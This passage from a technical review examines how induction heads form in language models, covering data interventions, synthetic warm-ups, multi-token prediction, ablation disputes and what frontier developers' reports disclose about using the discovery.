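*I*(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇*f*

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the example *z*, and *f* measures how strongly the head performs induction. The gradients ∇ measure how each quantity changes with the head's weights, and H describes the curvature of the loss. A training step on *z* moves the weights roughly in the direction −∇*L*(*z*), so an example scores highly if that step would strengthen induction.

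The most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows, and nonsense made of one short string repeated many times. To test whether these examples mattered, Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a public family built for research, and changed the data during the period when induction heads form. Repeating the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, made the heads form sooner, and removing them delayed the heads. Repeating or removing random examples had no such effect. But no small set of examples was essential, because induction heads still developed when the team removed 95% of the examples from that period.

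Next they had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest model and write programs to generate more artificial examples. By the end of the training period they studied, adding this data had raised the induction score by 10 to 16%, depending on the model. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558. Patterns from that model's own influential examples raised it by only 3%, so a developer could run the compute-intensive search on a tiny model and use the results in a larger one.

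The in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning, but concede that something else could be responsible. Repetitive data could also teach a model other ways of using its context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the heads as an ablation would.

The acceleration also had no visible lasting benefit. The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether influential examples were added or removed, and the added data barely changed general language modeling or factual recall.

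Such effects may matter less in large models than results from small ones suggest, because larger models need less help learning to copy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared at widely different times, and some runs of the smaller models never acquired it. At both 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

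A developer can also change how much each token counts in training without changing the text. *Patterning* (2026) reports that in a very small model, giving more weight to tokens that induction can predict made induction heads form sooner and grow stronger. When these tokens had four times the normal weight, models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero.

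### What survives when copying goes unrewarded

Şahin and colleagues also gave these tokens a weight of zero, but in a model with 1 billion parameters. Their method is called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Copying collapsed, but few-shot learning of new answers survived. To test whether training on fewer tokens explained this result, they trained a control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

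The overall average also conceals large differences between kinds of tasks. These are the scores, in percent, on the tasks that usually call for an answer not found in the prompt:

| Kind of task | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 |
| Translating single words | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Sentence-level | 39.2 | 9.4 |

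HAPAX did about as well or better in every category except the last. In some tasks the correct answer often appears among the examples, so a model can score well by copying a likely label. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples with the correct answer, the ordinary model's sentence-level score fell to 4.7% and HAPAX's rose to 18.1%. Copying labels therefore explains much of the ordinary model's lead. HAPAX was still worse at tasks that require picking the answer out of the prompt. Of the statistically significant differences on these tasks, all but one favored the ordinary model. Trends were similar at 2.8 billion parameters.

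These results also affect how to interpret the in-context learning score in the Pythia experiments. When Şahin and colleagues calculated a similar score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden rise, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX's. Adding repetitive data should therefore raise the usual score even if the model gets no better at learning tasks from examples. Bi-Induct's flat benchmark results are to be expected if copying practice mainly improves copying.

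HAPAX is a research tool and would be a poor way to train a production model. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for ordinary training and 2.70 for the control. The HAPAX model therefore gave the correct token about a third as much probability as the ordinarily trained model did.

### Warming up on artificial data

Bi-Induct spreads its exercises through the natural text. Other researchers put all their artificial data first, in a short warm-up often called pre-pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple programs, such as balanced brackets or sorted lists. Warming up on brackets raised the accuracy of small two-layer models from 10% to 98% in a test of associative recall with 30 pairs. Induction heads are well suited to this task, but the paper leaves the exact mechanism for later work.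 After a different warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, a larger model needed only 55% of the usual data to reach the usual loss on web text.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for induction heads in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell changes by the same rule, based only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The team used small random neural networks as the rules and trained models to predict how the grids would change. Each sequence has its own rule, which the model has to infer from the context. After this warm-up, the models had 22 times as many prefix-matching heads as models with random weights. This is a weak comparison, because a random network has hardly any such heads and training on ordinary text would also produce them. It would be better to count the heads after models with and without the warm-up had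 been trained on language.

The warm-up used 164 million tokens and lowered perplexity by about 4 to 6% in models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. It also beat a warm-up on the same amount of natural text. Dan Lee and colleagues suggest that the automata help induction heads form, although the researchers designed the data to teach models to infer rules. Induction heads may therefore explain the gain, but it is unclear whether they were the reason for the method.

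The gain may not be real at matched compute. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of the automata experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then made the random starting values of the token embeddings 50 times smaller. This change alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0% and eliminated the automata's advantage.

They then compared several kinds of warm-up with natural text at equal compute, and none gave a lower loss on natural text. This was true even when the model had only 100 million tokens of natural text and trained on them many times, and also for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. A warm-up did help when it was added to 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text without counting the extra compute, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

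Stern and colleagues suspect that models forget what they learn during the warm-up. Their models became worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as training on natural text began. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve the final loss. Bi-Induct also mixed in its exercises, and they did not help either.

A warm-up might still improve abilities that don't show up in the average loss. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) tested a warm-up in which models track a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. The warm-up added only about 1% to the training tokens. In a model with 135 million parameters, it raised the score on questions requiring several dependent steps by up to 3.9 points without improving perplexity. Replacing the stack with a queue,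 where the first item added is the first removed, eliminated the gain. Mixing the exercises throughout training was much less effective than putting them first, so preventing forgetting may not be enough to make artificial data useful.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiments, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They warmed up models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on sequences of interleaved brackets. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this beat an equally long warm-up on natural text by about one point on a set of ten benchmarks. It also made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, with all four mixtures of training data and at all three sizes. It had no consistent effect on grammar, which earlier researchers had thought explained the benefit.

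This is the best evidence that exercises in looking back through a context can help with ordinary tasks. But it measures copying, not induction heads, so it doesn't show that induction heads produced the gain. The choice of exercise also matters a great deal. Removing duplicates from a list was among the better warm-ups in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it lowered their 3-billion-parameter models' scores by 7.2 points. They suggest that a model can remove duplicates by keeping a record of which tokens it has seen, without finding any particular earlier position.

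The bracket results are hard to reconcile with those of Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured loss. Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues reported better benchmark scores but did not claim a lower loss or vary the starting weights. The natural-text control may also have been too weak, because Yamaguchi and colleagues reset the optimizer after every warm-up, erasing the running averages it uses to update the weights. When Stern and colleagues did this to a model trained only on natural text, its final loss got worse. Repeating the bracket experiments with better starting weights and an uninterrupted control would show how much of the one-point gain remains.

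It is also unclear whether the gain would last in a production model. At 3 billion parameters, the advantage over a model with no warm-up was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the advantage averaged 0.6 points. That model trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, though, and its advantage was largest at the end of training, at 1.0 point. Baichuan-M1 trained on 200 times as many tokens as the longest of these runs.

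## What published frontier training recipes say

The largest warm-up experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters. Companies now release models more than a hundred times that size, often with a technical report that describes the design and explains the main choices. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), both from Chinese companies, explain their choices in unusual detail, and the second cites Olsson and colleagues. Two reports are too few to show how often developers mention induction heads. Finding that out would require searching the other reports too, including those for Llama 3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and OLMo 3.

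### What developers changed, and why

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. MiniMax-M2 has 230 billion and uses 10 billion. Both are transformers with a few large changes to the original design:

| Change | What it does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions (both) | Makes the dot product of a query and a key depend on the distance between them | Represents word order |
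| Grouped attention (M2) | Lets several heads share one set of keys and values | Saves memory |
| Latent attention (DeepSeek-V3) | Stores a small compressed vector from which the model can rebuild each head's keys and values | Saves memory |
| Expert layers (both) | Replace an MLP with many small ones and use only a few for each token | Add capacity at little extra compute |

DeepSeek explains its architecture mostly in terms of efficiency. It adopted latent attention for "efficient inference" and expert layers for economical training, and its explanation does not mention induction heads. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also gives training and inference efficiency as the reason for expert layers, and adds that the team chose proven designs to limit risk. Limiting risk is a reason to pass over a change such as smeared keys, which no one has publicly tested at this scale.

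DeepSeek's later designs save still more memory. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an attention layer merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value, and each token attends only to the entries that best match its query. If A and B fall into one group, a search for A could therefore retrieve information about B without a previous-token head. This looks a little like a smeared key, but the stated goal is efficiency on texts of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer version of this attention in all but the first two of its 40 layers, and emphasises the lower cost of running agents.

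### MiniMax's failed sliding windows

MiniMax did use induction-head research, in a design that it later abandoned. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, was a hybrid of linear and full attention. The hybrid matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was worse at reasoning through several dependent steps. For M2, the company instead tried sliding windows, which limit some heads to recent tokens. It began training a model with full attention, then restricted part of its attention and trained it on hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens.

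A head with a window of 1,000 tokens can't copy a name that last appeared 5,000 tokens ago. MiniMax therefore looked for heads that do such long-distance work, including induction heads and "retrieval heads", which find relevant information in a long text. According to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), a post by the group behind the SGLang software, the team used this analysis to tune the windows. It also varied the proportion of windowed attention and the position encoding. None of the variants was good enough:

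| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| HELMET, in-context learning | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER, several facts in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several facts in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation using reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

MMLU scores would not have revealed a problem. The differences after fine-tuning were less uniform than LMSYS suggests in its post. On two customer-service tests, the windowed model scored higher on one (67.5 to 62.3) and lower on the other (21.0 to 32.5). Its clear losses were mainly on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens.

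In a Hugging Face post, MiniMax (2025) offered the explanation that many long-distance attention patterns, including induction heads, had formed early in pretraining and that later training could hardly change them. A developer could leave those heads with full attention, but MiniMax thought it nearly impossible to find them all. The company's own copy of the post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, credits the account to Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining.

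If this is right, the phase change matters to designers because it settles where a model does its long-distance copying. A model that has windows from the beginning can form its long-distance induction heads in the layers that still see the whole text, while a model converted to windows later may already have formed them in other layers. This could help explain why other companies can use so little full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in a group of seven models from 2026, a median of one quarter of the layers could search the whole text.

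However, MiniMax published no measurements of the heads themselves. Sliding windows cut off every kind of long-distance attention, so the scores don't show how much of the damage came from losing induction. The company kept full attention because of those scores and because the software for the alternatives was immature. This is a documented use of the discovery as a diagnostic tool, but it produced no demonstrated gain.

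### Multi-token prediction

One widely adopted change to training does have a measured connection with induction. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several future tokens at each position instead of one. The loss for *n* tokens is

*L*ₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(*x*ₜ₊ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), with *i* running from 1 to *n*

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained models to predict several future tokens at once, using a shared network with a separate output layer for each token. They removed one shared layer for every output layer they added, to keep the number of parameters equal. With 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than the model trained to predict only the next token. Multi-token prediction made the smallest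 models worse at programming. On multiple-choice language tests, 7-billion-parameter models did no better when trained to predict two tokens and slightly worse when trained to predict four.

To find out why the method helped, the team trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on children's stories. In 100 test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random names of two tokens each. Which name comes next depends on the story, but once a name has appeared, a model can predict its second token from its first by induction alone.

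Models with up to 30 million parameters became much better at induction when they were trained to predict two tokens instead of one. Some of those trained to predict one token learned practically no induction. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters, and in larger models two-token prediction slightly hurt. Each result comes from only two runs, and the team used the test scores to choose the best checkpoint. Adding books to the training data also removed the advantage at all but the two smallest sizes, because the richer text was enough to teach induction early.

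Gloeckle and colleagues think that predicting further ahead teaches a model to move information between positions. They also give an argument from information theory. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, let H measure uncertainty, and let I(X;Y) be the information that the two tokens share. Ordinary training aims to reduce

H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X;Y)

and two-token training aims to reduce

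H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y | X)

The main difference is that the shared information counts twice, because the last term appears again at the next position. In a two-token name, both tokens identify the character, so the model benefits more from working out who comes next.

DeepSeek cites this work as its inspiration for multi-token prediction but gives other reasons for adopting it. The method supplies more training signal from the same text and may encourage the model to plan ahead. The extra predictions can also speed up text generation, since the main model can check several proposed tokens at once. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model accepts 80 to 90% of the proposed second tokens and generates text 1.8 times as fast.

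DeepSeek also changed the design in a way that affects induction. Its extra module combines the main model's vector at position *i* with the embedding of token *i* + 1, and predicts token *i* + 2. Suppose the sequence A B appears twice in a text. At the first A, the module receives the main model's vector for A and the embedding of B. Just before the second A, it receives the embedding of A and has to predict B. It can search the earlier positions for the vector for A and copy the B combined with it. A single attention layer in the module can therefore perform induction, provided the main model's vectors still identify their own tokens.

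This seems to be a side effect, since DeepSeek says it chose the arrangement so that each prediction could depend on the one before. The arrangement also means Gloeckle and colleagues' result may not carry over. Their output layers receive no such pairs, which puts more pressure on the shared network to learn induction. DeepSeek's module could learn some of the induction itself, and the main model can run without the module after training.

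MiniMax tested multi-token prediction in a model that used 2 billion of its 17.8 billion parameters for each token. After 500 billion training tokens, the method had raised the score on MATH from 19.6 to 21.3 and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 29.7 to 30.1, while MMLU fell from 39.8 to 39.7. MiniMax again cites two advantages, a richer training signal and faster generation. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) cites the same two and lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that have adopted DeepSeek's version.

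Gloeckle and colleagues used the discovery of induction heads to study multi-token prediction, but the method didn't come from that discovery. Other researchers had already used it for language models in 2020. Better induction also probably doesn't explain the method's success in large models, because the improvement in induction had disappeared at 100 million parameters.

### What an earlier start could save

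One possible reason developers haven't done more to help induction heads form is that the heads already form early, so speeding them up would save little training time. Olsson and colleagues observed them forming between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is a tiny part of a modern training run. Inkling's total in the table comes from Raschka and includes images, audio and video.

| Model | Training tokens | Share completed at 2.5 billion | Share completed at 5 billion |
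|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 0.017% | 0.034% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 29.2 trillion | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| Inkling | 45 trillion | 0.006% | 0.011% |

Olsson and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 2% fits a run of a few hundred billion tokens, which was normal for a large model at the time. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 processor-hours. At that rate, 5 billion tokens took 900 processor-hours, or less than half an hour on its cluster of 2,048 processors. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per processor, skipping this stage would have saved $1,800 of the $5.6 million total.

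Larger batches could delay the phase change, but probably not by enough to matter. With batches of 4,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads appear after about 150 steps, or 2.5 billion tokens. This estimate is only a rough check because it extrapolates far beyond the small batches in which they measured the final loss.

If induction heads formed sooner, anything that develops from them might too. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Each step contains about 2 million tokens, so the model reaches step 16,000 after some 34 billion tokens. Even if earlier induction heads could eliminate all of that training, a 15-trillion-token run would be only about 0.2% shorter.

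This limit applies to the benefit of an earlier start, not to a lasting improvement in the finished model. In a 15-trillion-token run, a change that lets the model reach the same final loss with 1% fewer tokens saves 150 billion tokens, 30 times as many as skipping the first 5 billion.

The small saving is therefore a good reason to ignore copying exercises that only speed up the phase change, but not to ignore shifted keys, which lowered the loss in Baichuan's experiments well after induction heads should have formed.

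### Do large models need induction heads to learn from examples?

Developers would also have less reason to care about induction heads if large models hardly used them for few-shot learning. Researchers disagree about this.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked every head by its prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten of 1,024 heads in Llama) or 3% with those heads' average outputs on other text. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

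In several tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it followed a hidden pattern and "Bar" if it didn't. In the repetition task, for example, X H X H is "Foo" and Z E W F is "Bar". In the word-pair task, the labels distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The table gives percent accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
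|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In another test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that came after earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama, this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2 it hurt more, and blocking the top 3% lowered repetition accuracy to 61.2%. The loss therefore seems to come from the induction pattern itself. Removing heads also hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit it got from ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it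 by 11.8%.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks, with ten examples each. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads at a time by replacing the heads' outputs with average outputs. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but some of those induction heads might also have been function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. When they instead spared the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still did serious damage.

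Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads may explain part of the disagreement, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for it, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% of both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. If Llama-3-8B is similar, few of the ten heads whose removal lowered its repetition score by 32 points were strong function-vector heads.

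The choice of tasks probably matters more. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks, in which the correct label normally appears among the examples, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label is very useful. Yin and Steinhardt describe their tasks as ones where the answer to the final question is not in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues' experiment with training against copying also suggests that the choice of tasks matters. Large models may therefore need induction heads for only some kinds of few-shot learning.

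Both teams may also have missed some of the relevant heads. *HeadVis*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Luger, Kamath and colleagues, describes "fuzzy" induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match tokens by meaning, grammar or sound. One attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", and predicts another line break. Scores based on exact repetition don't pick out these heads, so removing the top scorers could leave much of the fuzzy matching intact. Exact copying may need very few heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that three or four were necessary for it in each of three models with roughly 1 billion parameters.

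DeepSeek's account of V3's design gives induction heads no part. A simple explanation is that ordinary transformers form them without help, while memory and compute requirements become a bigger problem as models grow. The dispute over whether induction heads drive few-shot learning can't explain the omission. DeepSeek published its report in December 2024, two months before Yin and Steinhardt's paper, when the usual view was still that induction heads drive it. Companies also need models that can copy names and code accurately from long texts, whichever heads handle few-shot learning.

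### What closed companies disclose, and what silence means

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the designs of their strongest models largely private. Anthropic still publishes research on attention heads, but its aim is to understand trained models. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) broke down the attention layers of an 18-layer model into simpler components. Some of these performed induction and relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads. Its main aim was to explain why a model attends where it does. *HeadVis* introduces a tool for browsing heads and the text that activates them, and Anthropic released part of its code. Neither work proposes a change to how Claude is trained.

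It would be a mistake to conclude from this that closed companies don't use the discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has used it, and that a company that has would mention it only 30% of the time. If the company publishes nothing on the subject, the chance falls only to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

These numbers are invented, but MiniMax's case shows how easily such work can stay hidden. The company accidentally left code for sliding-window attention in its public release of M2. When people asked why the finished model didn't use it, MiniMax answered in October 2025 with its account of induction heads. The technical report, published seven months later, mentions induction heads only in a single parenthesis.

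A detailed description of a model's architecture can show that a feature is absent rather than just unmentioned. In DeepSeek-V3's equations, each token's keys and values are calculated only from the vector at that token's position, so the main attention layers don't use a smeared key or a short convolution at that step. Training data are harder to check, because companies rarely release them. MiniMax reports that some of M2's long training sequences consisted of documents on related themes, much like the sequences that Shi and colleagues assembled. It presents them as a source of long texts and doesn't say where the idea came from.
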